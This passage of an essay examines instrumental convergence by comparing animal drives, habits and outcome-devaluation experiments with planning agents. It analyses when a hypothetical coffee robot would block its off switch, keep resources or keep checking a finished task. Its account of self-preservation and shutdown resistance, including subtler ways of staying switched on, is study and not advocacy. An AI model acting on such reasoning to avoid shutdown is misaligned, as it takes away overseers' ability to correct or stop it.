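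This is awkward for both sides of the debate about AI. The pessimists say that more resources nearly always help. Where that is true for an animal, selection also tends to produce unconditional seeking, so relentlessness would not distinguish evolved drives from plans. A planner would also seek resources nearly all the time there, and the two mechanisms would produce different behaviour only in rare situations. The optimists' distinction makes a large difference to behaviour only where seeking is often not worthwhile, and there selection would tend to favour responsive drives too.

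The rare situations may still matter most, and one of them could be when people try to switch a machine off. The model also assumes that *p* stays the same long enough for selection to act. If *p* suddenly falls from 0.95 to 0.30, animals with a fixed drive keep seeking, perhaps for many generations, and lose 0.40 on average. A planner that notices the change can stop the same day. This speed of adjustment is a planner's main advantage over a drive, and it matters most when the world changes in ways that the drive's history did not include.

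### Orangutans and dominance

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun used animals as evidence that instrumental subgoals are weak. He argued that if subgoals were as strong as hardwired objectives, solitary species like the orangutan would try to dominate others, and they do not. His reasoning appears to be that selection gave social animals a drive to dominate, but gave none to orangutans because they live mostly alone. On this view, power should still be useful to an orangutan as a means to other things, so since orangutans do not pursue it, instrumental subgoals must have little influence on behaviour.

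Male orangutans do show dominance, however. Adult males come in two forms. Flanged males have large cheek pads and a throat sac, make loud long-distance calls, and may be twice the size of unflanged males, which lack these features. In *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* (2024), Scott, Banes and colleagues report on wild orangutans in Gunung Palung National Park in Borneo. Flanged males either keep apart or fight and wound each other. When a second male approached a female and an unflanged male, he displaced the unflanged male in 60 per cent of cases. The researchers saw a flanged male displaced only once, by another flanged male. Of the infants conceived during the sampling period, the five whose fathers they could identify all had flanged fathers.

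LeCun is right that open contests are rare. Scott and colleagues saw only six interactions between flanged males in 3,434 hours of observation, too few to work out a ranking. But males may avoid each other because they expect a fight, so the rarity of clashes does not show that they are indifferent to rank.

On Sumatra, dominance matters even more to a male's prospects. *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans* (Dunkel, Arora and colleagues, 2013) describes local dominant males that can stay with a fertile female for weeks and almost monopolise mating with her. A weaker flanged male who calls for females also attracts the dominant male, who is likely to chase him away. This may be why many Sumatran males stay unflanged for years. At the Sumatran site of Suaq, researchers saw one male grow flanges in a combined 58 years of observing unflanged males. At Tuanan in Borneo, where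 males fight more but weaker flanged males probably have better chances of mating, they saw four grow flanges in 35 years. The difference in these rates fell just short of statistical significance, but counts of flanged and unflanged males at each site fit the same pattern.

At Ketambe, also on Sumatra, an intruder replaced the dominant male. One unflanged male then grew flanges and challenged the intruder. If Dunkel and colleagues are right about why males wait, male orangutans' drive for dominance responds to the chance of success, much as the sunbirds' defence responds to nectar.

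Ecology plausibly explains the remaining difference between orangutans and more quarrelsome species. Biologists distinguish *contest competition*, in which an animal can keep others away from a resource, from *scramble competition*, in which it can only use the resource faster than they do. *Cofeeding at rich clumped food patches in free-ranging dogs* explains that contests make sense when food lies in a rich clump that one animal can hold. When food is thinly spread, or when there is enough for everyone, fighting wastes time the animal could spend eating. Orangutans range widely and mostly alone, and a male cannot guard several scattered females or all the fruit in a forest.

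Feeding stations allow a rough check of this explanation, because they put food in one place and draw females to it. Scott and colleagues found that the most successful male fathered an average of about 57 per cent of infants at two Bornean sites with feeding stations, compared with about 33 per cent at two wild Bornean sites. The researchers think the stations may have made it easier for one male to monopolise females. The evidence is thin, though, because each site supplied few infants, and at one of the sites with feeding stations the researchers had sampled only one flanged male.

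We also cannot infer the amount of competition from an animal's diet. *Rates of agonism among female primates* compared many species and did not find the expected link between how much fruit or foliage they ate and how often females fought. To explain the orangutans' behaviour, we need to know whether an individual could have defended the particular food or mates, and at what cost.

LeCun's argument works only if dominance would have benefited the orangutans and they still failed to pursue it. If dominance would not have benefited them, a planned subgoal of seeking it would have disappeared whether it was strong or weak, so its absence does not show that such subgoals are weak. Male orangutans do fight, but probably because of a selected drive, so their fights do not measure the strength of planned subgoals either. To measure that, a researcher would need an animal that had worked out that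 power would serve its goals and then made little effort to get it.

Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence at the time of the debate, also thought LeCun had claimed too much. Turner accepted that orangutans are some evidence that minds of a certain kind can exist without prioritising power. But they do not show that subgoals are weak, and a machine's mind might be organised quite differently. He thought the participants should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given a particular environment and their beliefs about what the machine's objective might be. If training might produce a machine that does not act optimally, they should have asked how probable it is that the machine would learn to seek power. A comparison between species answers neither question, because it leaves out the machine's environment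 and its possible objectives.

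## How a planner adopts a subgoal and drops it

The answers to Turner's questions about power-seeking depend on a machine's goal and its surroundings. A planner takes both into account when it decides whether to acquire a resource. It starts with a final goal and a model of what its actions lead to. It uses the model to predict how well it would achieve the goal with and without the resource, then chooses the better plan. Philosophers and computer scientists call this *means-end reasoning*.

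### What a subgoal is worth

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky assigns a value of 1 to the survival of the sister with pneumonia and 0 to her death. She has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30 per cent chance without it. Giving her penicillin therefore has an expected value of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected value of 0.3, so the planner gives it.

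The difference of 0.6 is what the penicillin contributes. Getting hold of it may also use up something the planner needs, so the worth of a subgoal is

*W* = *A*(with) − *A*(without) − *c*

where *A* is how fully the agent expects to achieve its final goal, with the resource or without it, and *c* is the cost of getting the resource, measured in the same units. If fetching the penicillin leaves the sister alone for an hour and lowers her chances by 0.1, *W* is 0.5. If the planner then learns that it had the two survival rates the wrong way round, *W* falls to −0.7.

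*A*(without) stands for the best plan that does not use the resource, which may be quite good. Yudkowsky's chocolate lover orders a chocolate pizza by phone after hearing about the earthquake. Someone who likes the pizza nearly as much as the supermarket's chocolate has little need for a car, even when the supermarket is fully stocked.

Bostrom uses the same subtraction to value information, and points out that in this simple model the result, before costs, is never negative. The same should be true of most resources. Injecting penicillin can do harm, but an agent loses nothing by having a bottle in the cupboard if it doesn't have to use it. If resources cost nothing, then, a planner would never have a reason to refuse one. This is the simplest form of the pessimists' case, and it depends heavily on *c*. Bostrom accepts that costs can be decisive, and suggests that even an agent with no rivals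 might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresaw no use for it or because developing it would cost more than it was worth.

The values of different subgoals can't be added together. The chocolate lover needs the car keys, the car and the drive to get chocolate from the shop. Each is worth as much as the whole trip, because the trip fails without it, but all three together yield the chocolate only once. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns against this double counting, and explains that an event's instrumental value depends on what follows it or is expected to follow. So the earthquake makes the keys, the car and the drive worthless at the same time.

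### One cup of coffee

The formula makes it possible to check what Russell and LeCun each assumed about the coffee robot. Suppose the robot's only goal is to deliver one cup. Delivery is worth 1 and failure 0. There is a chance *d* that somebody switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot can block the switch, which works perfectly and costs *c*. Without the block it expects to achieve 1 − *d*, and with the block it expects to achieve 1, so blocking is worth

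*W* = 1 − (1 − *d*) − *c* = *d* − *c*

The robot blocks the switch only if *d* is greater than *c*. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has achieved its goal whether or not it blocks the switch, so blocking is worth −*c*.

| Chance of switch-off | Cost of blocking | Worth before delivery | Worth after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| 1% | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 1% | 0 | +0.01 | 0 |
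| 0.0001% | 0 | +0.000001 | 0 |

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell says that if there is any chance, "however small", that a human will switch the robot off, the robot will necessarily press the button that disables the human. This is true in the bottom two rows, where pressing the button carries no penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, the robot presses it only if the chance of being switched off is above 5 per cent. A commenter on *Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay responding to the debate, noticed that Russell was assuming no penalty and described a robot that holds down its zap button, "assuming free zaps". When Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous, Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the model he had defined. That is correct, but a real robot might face a penalty for pressing the button.

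Only things that affect the coffee count towards *c*, because the robot in Russell's model has no other goal. An injury to the person adds nothing to *c*. The retaliation Zador describes counts because a robot under attack may fail to deliver the coffee. If blocking the switch provokes people into stopping the robot one time in ten, that alone makes *c* equal to 0.1. If pressing the button makes the coffee late, and late coffee is worth 2 per cent less, that adds another 0.02.

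The penalty *c* also depends on how the robot blocks the switch. Zador remarked that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable forcefield round its off switch instead of killing anybody. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. A block that provokes no one has a lower *c* than an attack, so the danger of retaliation may lead a planner to choose subtler ways of staying on rather than give up that aim.

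LeCun's claim that self-preservation disappears after delivery is correct for this robot if blocking the switch takes effort. If blocking takes no effort, the robot is indifferent, and its goal gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. Even when the claim holds, if the robot disabled somebody on the way to the coffee machine, that person is still disabled after the coffee arrives, and reviving them would take effort that brings no more coffee. Likewise, a planner that no longer needs a resource stops trying to get it but does not necessarily give back what it has.

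LeCun's claim also requires that the goal end at delivery. *Fetch The Coffee!* contrasts a simple trolley with a cup holder, whose designers decided in advance how it fetches coffee, with a general-purpose servant that understands spoken instructions and could also go and ask a colleague about a meeting. The servant's objective is to fulfil requests, and it works out that the current request calls for coffee. Delivering the cup completes that subgoal, but staying switched on remains useful for later requests, and the more requests the servant expects, the more it would lose by being shut down. LeCun's claim fits the trolley better, but the trolley may have no model of its off switch, in which case it would never plan to protect itself.

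### When a subgoal lapses

Designers of artificial agents need rules for when an agent should give up a goal. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, included explicit conditions for dropping a goal in their theory. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, then defined three kinds of commitment. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention if it comes to believe that achieving it is impossible. An *open-minded* agent keeps an intention only as long as the intention is still one of its goals.

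Suppose a blindly committed agent, a single-minded agent and an open-minded agent all intend to reach the supermarket when they hear that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there. The blindly committed agent drives there anyway. So does the single-minded agent, because the road is intact and it can still reach the supermarket. Only the open-minded agent can cancel the trip, once reaching the supermarket is no longer one of its goals. Milind Tambe gives a rule that covers all these cases in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues. Under this rule, an agent may end an action only when the action is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.

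LeCun's picture of a robot that stops protecting itself once its work is done needs four things to be true:

1. The final goal can be finished.
2. The agent's model registers that it has been.
3. The agent recalculates what the subgoal is worth.
4. No other goal needs the same means.

How often an agent has an occasion to stop (*q* earlier) depends partly on whether its goal can be finished and whether other goals need the same means. The agent's model and its recalculation affect how reliably it stops on those occasions (*r*).

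The picture is most clearly wrong when the goal can never be finished, as with Olds's trading system. The system may still drop a means that stops working, such as an account with a bank that has closed, but it will look for another.

A planner can keep pursuing a subgoal after the goal is complete if it mistakenly believes the goal is unfinished. If the robot's camera fails to detect the cup on the table, the robot still values the block at *d* − *c* and goes on protecting itself. Conversely, a robot that wrongly believes it has delivered the coffee will let somebody turn it off before the coffee arrives. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually *believe* it has achieved what it intended. To prove that it has actually done so, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, which they say is often difficult for real agents to satisfy.

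An agent can also know that the coffee has arrived but fail to conclude that it no longer needs to stay on, because it stored the judgement that staying on was useful and never revised it. Georgeff and colleagues explain that conventional software carries out each task without any memory of why. Planners store such judgements to save calculation. The simplest version of Yudkowsky's decision system has no subgoals, since every action leads directly to an outcome. Subgoals appear when a planner notices that some state, such as being inside the car, tends to lead to the goal however the planner got there. It can then plan for that state separately, which takes far less calculation. The shortcut fails when the way of reaching the state matters, as it would if someone got into the car by ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

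Finally, a robot can keep using a means it adopted for one goal because it also serves another. Suppose the robot also has to wash up, which is worth half as much as delivering the coffee, and there is again a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. After delivery, the block does nothing for the coffee, but it adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to what the robot expects from washing up. Subtracting the 0.05 lost by blocking leaves a net gain of 0.05. The robot therefore keeps blocking for a new reason, though an observer might take this for a survival instinct. This will happen more often with money, energy and time than with cocoa powder, because they are useful for so many things.

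### An agent that is never quite sure

Bostrom argues that an agent may keep gathering resources even if its goal has a definite end point. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that all meet the specification. It could then check again, in case the first check was faulty. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but if nothing else had a higher expected value, the agent would keep checking and acquiring the resources to do so.

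Bostrom limits the argument to cases with "no relevant cost to the agent". This condition matters because even a tiny cost can make the agent stop checking. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it has made a mistake. Each check has a 90 per cent chance of finding a mistake that earlier checks missed, and the agent can correct any mistake it finds for free. As a fraction of what the paperclips are worth, the first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If checks are free, every one is worth making. If each costs 0.0005, the agent stops after two. If each costs a billionth, it stops after seven.

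Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove a more general result. (The Russell is Stuart Russell.) They consider an agent that can pay a fixed cost for each piece of evidence before it makes a choice, such as whether to leave the paperclips alone or correct them. If it decides optimally when to stop, the average number of checks is at most

(value of perfect information) / (cost of one check)

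and the agent stops with probability 1. Perfect information is worth at most 0.01 to the paperclip maker, so at a cost of 0.0005 per check it will make no more than 20 checks on average. In some cases there is no fixed maximum, because the evidence can keep pointing both ways, but long runs become exponentially less likely.

A penalty for each check makes an agent stop checking only if the agent may weigh that penalty against its remaining doubt. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) distinguishes a search that incurs a penalty for each computation and can stop at any point from an exact search, which can stop only when it has certified its answer. An agent that had to certify beyond any possible doubt that it had 32 paperclips could never stop, however large the penalty for each test, because it might always have misread the last result.

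The same reasoning applies to the coffee robot after delivery. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the coffee arrived, and could correct the failure if it had not. Staying on matters only in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, so with a 20 per cent chance of switch-off, blocking is worth 0.01 × 0.2 − *c*, or 0.002 − *c*. If *c* is 0.05, the robot lets its owner turn it off. If *c* is zero, even slight doubt is enough to make it keep blocking. Russell's "however small" and the failure of LeCun's reply both depend on the assumption that the robot loses nothing by protecting itself.

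Another way to end the checking is to let the agent tolerate some doubt. In *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's later book, a commenter suggests that the AI could settle for being 89 to 95 per cent certain, but adds that Bostrom considered similar ideas and still thought such an AI would be extremely difficult to constrain. If 95 per cent certainty counts as complete success, the agent gains nothing from further checks once it reaches that level. It then has no reason to continue, but it has no reason to stop either unless checking has some downside. A deadline also helps. If the goal is to deliver coffee within ten minutes, no check after that can change whether the robot succeeded.

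Another commenter cites the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people accept an answer that is good enough and move on to the next problem. An agent with another problem to work on has a reason to stop checking, because recounting paperclips takes time away from that problem. So although other goals can keep an agent gathering resources, as the washing-up did, they can also stop it from using those resources on tiny doubts about a finished task.

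The paperclip maker has no next problem, so its costs have to come from elsewhere. Bostrom expects the cost of acquiring resources to keep falling as technology improves, so he thinks it might go on building safeguards indefinitely despite steeply declining returns. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes a fixed cost. In the example, each check is worth a tenth of the previous one, so if the cost also fell to a tenth each time, an agent that found the first check worthwhile would find every later one worthwhile too. The paperclip maker's designers could make it stop by adding to its objective a small fixed penalty for every action, which would not shrink as resources became easier to acquire.

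## Experiments that make the outcome worthless

The coffee robot keeps protecting itself after the delivery if it relies on a stored judgement. Psychologists can test whether an animal also relies on stored judgements by spoiling a reward while the animal is away from the task, then seeing whether it still works for that reward.

### Spoiling the reward

In the standard *outcome devaluation* experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away, lets the rat eat some of the same pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few rounds, the rat refuses the pellets. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it delivers nothing.

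Experimenters have to withhold pellets in the last stage, because otherwise the rat could learn from each disgusting mouthful to press less, even if it had never known that the lever produces pellets. Without pellets, the rat can press less from the start only by combining its knowledge that the lever produces these pellets with its separately learned knowledge that they are now disgusting. Any rat will eventually slow down when nothing arrives, so experimenters compare it with rats that had the same pellets and the same sickness on different days.

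Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the first clear result in 1981. Rats that had fallen ill after eating the pellets pressed the lever less than rats that had fallen ill at other times, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned pellets with 100 presses slowed down once the pellets had become disgusting, but rats that had earned them with 500 presses kept pressing much as if the pellets were still good. Bouton (2021) points out in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that such a rat keeps working for food it would reject if offered.

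Devaluation changes what the outcome is worth, while a companion test called *omission* changes how the action affects the outcome. The reward now arrives without a press, and every press delays it, so the animal does best by leaving the lever alone.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran both tests on mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. All the mice first spent several days learning the task. In the final stage of training, a press earned a drink every 30 seconds on average, and some mice had two daily sessions while others had seven. Before each devaluation test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked for 45 minutes, either of the flavour it had worked for or of the other one. It then had ten minutes with the lever and no drinks. The 27 mice showed the same pattern as Adams's rats. Those with two sessions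 pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other, while those with seven sessions pressed about equally often in both cases.

In the omission test, a drink came every 20 seconds unless a press reset the timer. Mice with seven sessions pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. The next day, with no drinks on offer, they still pressed more.

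In another experiment, with 39 mice, Manusky and colleagues temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain that habits depend on. Mice trained for seven sessions then behaved like mice trained for two, on both tests. Their knowledge of the lever must therefore have survived the longer training, but a habit had been overriding it.

The pigeons that lost food by pecking faced nearly the same arrangement as the mice in the omission test. The pigeons' pecking was inherited, whereas the mice lost their drinks by making a learned response, and they failed the test only after days of practice.

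### Stored and recomputed values

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed the standard explanation in 2005. An animal has two ways to estimate what an action is worth. It can store a value for the action and adjust it after each result, or it can keep a model of what its actions lead to and calculate the value when it has to choose. Computer scientists call these methods *model-free* and *model-based*.

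In the simplest model-free method, the stored value *Q* changes after each press according to the rule

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

where *r* is the worth of what the press has just brought and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the animal learns. The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what the animal got and what it expected. Suppose that a pellet is worth 1 and α is 0.1. Starting from zero, *Q* reaches 0.65 after ten rewarded presses and 0.99 after fifty. A planner gets its value by multiplying the chance that a press brings a pellet by the worth of a pellet, which here gives 1 × 1.

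If the pellet then becomes worthless, the planner calculates the value of pressing as 1 × 0 = 0 before it presses again. The stored number isn't linked to pellets, so only the results of further presses can change it.

| Presses since the pellet lost its value | Planner's value | Stored value, if each press brings a result worth 0 | Stored value, with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
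| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |

A real test falls between the last two columns. Nothing arrives when the rat presses, and if the rat counts this as a result worth 0, its stored value for pressing falls, but it falls just as fast in a rat that still likes the pellets. The two rats' values differ at the start of the test only if the rats are planners, so the comparison between groups matters more than the number of presses.

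Stored values adapt even more slowly for actions further from the reward, so an agent that relies on them is slowest to abandon the steps furthest from its goal. Suppose a rat has to pull a chain and then press a lever to get food. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) sets out a fuller rule, in which the value of pulling the chain moves towards the stored value of pressing the lever, because pressing comes next. Suppose also that both values are 1 when the food becomes worthless, α is again 0.1, and the rat doesn't discount the short delay. After ten runs through the sequence, the value of pressing has fallen to 0.35, but the value of pulling has fallen only to 0.74. A planner would cut both to zero together.

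Stored values are useful because they are available at once, but each fits only the question it was stored for. A model can be used to answer almost any question about the future, given enough time. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the choice between the two as a trade-off between flexibility and computation.

Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Keramati and colleagues proposed instead that an animal stops to plan only when it expects to gain more than it loses by waiting. The loss is the animal's average rate of reward multiplied by the time that planning takes. If it usually gets a tenth of a pellet per second and planning takes half a second, planning has to improve its choice by more than 0.05 pellets. Early in training the stored values are uncertain, so planning may well change the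 choice. After long training they are precise, and planning seems unlikely to justify the delay. This fits the behaviour of rats in mazes, which at first pause at junctions to look each way but do so less often with practice. The paperclip maker made much the same calculation when it decided whether another check was worthwhile.

In this model, however, the animal estimates the benefit of planning from its stored values alone. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that some information, such as a spoken instruction to a human participant, may affect the planning system without changing the stored values. The estimated benefit of planning then stays low, even though planning would now change the decision. A well-practised agent may therefore know enough to stop but never use that knowledge.

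An agent can also combine the two methods. Carvalho and colleagues describe the *successor representation*, in which an agent stores a forecast of the situations it is likely to reach and multiplies that forecast by the situations' current value. If food loses its value, the agent's estimate drops at once. But if pressing the lever starts to delay the food, the stored forecast is wrong and the agent has to relearn it. This agent would pass the devaluation test but at first fail the omission test, so passing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an agent is fully planning.

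### Five failures to train habits in people

A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, with 31 participants, found that practice turns actions into habits in people, as it seems to in rats. People who had pressed keys for snacks on three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people with one day of training cut back.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. In their first experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist. Some had two training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Participants reduced their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74 percentage points on average, and their responses to the signal for the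 other wrist by 2. The longer training did not make them significantly less selective. The second experiment replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises and went up to 96 trials per signal, and the third used coins that lost their value in an imaginary stock market crash. Neither showed the expected effect of training.

The last two attempts, one in New York and one in Amsterdam, followed Tricomi's procedure closely. In Amsterdam, participants with one day of training pressed about 2,100 times on average and those with three days about 11,400 times, yet both groups cut back equally on the snack they had just eaten too much of. In a final test there that forced people to respond within a fraction of a second, they pressed about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

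These results do not mean that people have no habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, far longer than any of their own experiments. People may also form habits quickly but override them when they have time to think. Some of the later successes fit this idea. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, for instance, looked at people's fastest responses in a maze task and reports that long training had a reliable effect on their slips. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* trained people outside the laboratory with a phone game, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and won more.

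Researchers can also mistake a goal for a habit. Two other teams that repeated Tricomi's experiment found that most participants kept pressing even after a single day of training, and concluded that the task creates habits almost immediately. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, since someone who is full may be happy to win chocolate for later. In their own version, with 107 participants, the devalued outcome made people lose money, so they had no reason to save it up. Most people stopped working for it. The minority who adjusted less made up 24 of the 55 people with brief training and 12 of the 52 with long training, the opposite of what we would expect if they were acting out of habit. They also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the other participants did, which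 suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier data sets and found a similar link: the people who changed their behaviour least had also lost the least appetite for the snack. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so failed devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence. The other standard test also has problems when used with people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that failure for the version in which responding prevents a reward.

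### Other reasons to keep pressing

An animal can also ignore devaluation because it has learned too little. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017) tested rats after 2, 8, 16 or 31 sessions of training in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*. Only the rats with 16 sessions pressed significantly less after eating their fill of the food they had worked for. The rats with 31 sessions had presumably formed a habit. The rats with two sessions pressed a lever they had never used about as often as the one that had earned them food, so they may still have been learning what levers do. Iguchi and colleagues call the result exceptional, since other experiments found sensitivity after very little training. They suggest that their albino strain learns slowly. With only ten or eleven rats in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

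Practice doesn't always produce a habit in rats either. Bouton's group trained rats to press a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewards, the rats were still sensitive to devaluation, whereas about 360 rewards can be enough to create a habit in rats that may press at any time. Whether a habit formed depended on how predictable the reward was. The rats developed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but remained goal-directed when only half the tones did. Bouton proposes that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once they can predict the result.

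An animal can stop adjusting one action to a reward's value while still adjusting others. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports that after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward but still adjusted how often they licked and checked for food.

An animal may have to taste a food again to learn that it has lost its value, and this is the hardest finding to reconcile with a simple picture of planning. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then had one injection of lithium chloride. The rats pressed less the next time only if they had tasted the solution again in the meantime and found that it now disgusted them. Similarly, rats that learn to work for a food while hungry tend to press just as much when they are full, unless they have already eaten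 that food on a full stomach.

A planner multiplies the chance of getting food by the food's value, and in these rats that value seems to be stored and updated only by experience. If the stored value is out of date, recalculating gives the same answer as before. The coffee robot had the same problem when its camera missed the cup.

Rats don't always need to taste the food again before they cut back on an action. When rats had to push open a panel to reach the food, they pushed it less after the illness whether or not they had tasted the sugar again. Robert Rescorla also found that rats pressed levers and pulled chains less without tasting the food again, though his apparatus had no panel between the rat and its food. Balleine and colleagues think that whether rats need to taste the food again depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained 16 rats to perform two actions in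 sequence, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, and made half of them ill straight after drinking the sugar. These rats cut back on the second action but not on the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again also cut back on the first.

Balleine and colleagues attribute the quick change near the food to a Pavlovian process. If they are right, a simpler mechanism than planning responded to the food's lost value sooner than the planned action did. But the pigeons and chicks adapted very poorly when the *relation* between action and food changed, so such a response may be more sensitive to context than a plan on one measure and much less sensitive on another.

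### Habits and their surroundings

Habits are often more context-sensitive than goal-directed actions, in the everyday sense that they change more with the surroundings. Bouton reports that a rat's habit of pressing a lever weakens when researchers test the rat in a different box from the one where it learned the habit. Goal-directed pressing depends less on the box. Changing the box or giving an unexpected reward can also restore the rat's sensitivity to the food's value, which again suggests that a habit suppresses goal-directed control without destroying it.

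De Wit and colleagues mention a similar result in people. In a field experiment, those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the strength of the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. They were responding to the cinema, not to the taste. Someone who wanted popcorn would have eaten fresh popcorn in either place and left the stale popcorn alone.

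Testing an animal or a machine in a new place could be misleading. If it stops seeking a reward there, the tendency may be intact and only the cue missing, in which case the seeking would return with the cue. Devaluation avoids this problem because it keeps the cues the same and changes only the value of the outcome.

### Learned habits and selected drives

The experiments support part of what LeCun said about the coffee robot. When an animal presses a lever because it expects food it wants, the pressing can decline as soon as it stops wanting the food, without the animal first having to press and be disappointed. A planned subgoal should behave this way, and experiments have now found this behaviour in rats, mice and people. When the calculation no longer governed the mice's behaviour, they kept pressing even though they still had the knowledge that should have stopped them.

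These experiments compare planned actions with learned habits, whereas LeCun compared subgoals with hardwired objectives. Mice did not evolve to press levers for vanilla drinks. The evolved drives in these experiments are hunger and thirst. When the researchers let a mouse drink its fill, they relied on satiety, an evolved stop rule, to make the drink less attractive. The drive responded to the mouse's circumstances, but the habit did not. To test LeCun's comparison, researchers would need to give an evolved motive and a planned one the same reason to stop, and see which stopped first.

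The way these habits form is also a problem for the optimists. In the standard account, the heavily trained rat first pressed because pressing led to food it wanted, but after enough rewards it no longer needed that reason to press. Whether something similar can happen to AI systems that learn from repeated reward is a separate empirical question, and researchers have proposed devaluation tests of AI agents to investigate it. The problem could extend beyond single actions if an agent's choice of goals can also become habitual. The rat experiments don't show how likely either possibility is, but they do show that a behaviour can start as a means to an end and later persist without that end.

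### Scrub-jays and tomorrow's breakfast

A drive and a plan may also work together, when an animal has an evolved urge to do something and uses foresight to decide how. The best-known possible example is the western scrub-jay, a North American bird that hides food and retrieves it later.

In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007), Caroline Raby and colleagues in Cambridge kept each jay in a cage with a compartment at either end. Each bird spent three mornings shut in one compartment, which always had breakfast, and three in the other, which never did. The food was powdered, so the birds could eat it but not hide it. Then one evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole pine nuts and let them use both compartments. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast.

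A stored value for hiding nuts in a particular compartment cannot explain this, because the jays had never hidden anything in either compartment and so had no results to learn from. But they might have associated the second compartment with hunger, which might have prompted them to hide food there. In a second experiment, Raby and colleagues therefore gave the birds breakfast in both compartments, peanuts in one and dog biscuits in the other. When the jays could hide both foods in the evening, they tended to put each food where it was usually missing in the morning.

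Raby and colleagues concluded that the jays were planning for the next day. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, two psychologists who doubt that animals imagine the future as people do, replied that the birds might have an inherited tendency to spread each kind of food over different places. That tendency would produce the second result without any planning for breakfast, and a tendency to store food where it has been scarce would produce the first. Both tendencies would plausibly have helped the jays' ancestors, just as storing more food after an unreliable spell would have helped the ancestors of the marsh tits.

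Researchers also dispute whether an animal can provide for a need it doesn't feel at the time. Sérgio Correia and colleagues tested this in 2007 with a form of devaluation. A jay that has just eaten its fill of one food normally prefers to hide a different one. The researchers arranged for some of the birds to have had enough of that second food, and to want the first, by the time they could collect their stores. After some experience of this, those birds shifted their preference towards hiding the food they were currently tired of. This is harder to explain by present appetite, but because the birds needed that experience, they may have learned from earlier results.

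Even if the jays do plan, these experiments show them planning only what to hide and where. The urge to hide food at all is presumably an evolved drive, and the researchers never gave the birds a reason to stop hiding food.

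## Why planned subgoals can outlast their reasons

The chocolate lover in the earlier example abandoned the drive to the supermarket only because the radio happened to report the earthquake. To drop a subgoal, a planner has to notice that something has changed and reassess what the subgoal is worth. Both take effort, so it often makes sense to follow a plan for a while without checking it. Agents can also choose their goals by habit, and they can come to want something for its own sake that they first wanted as a means.

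### Plans that stay closed

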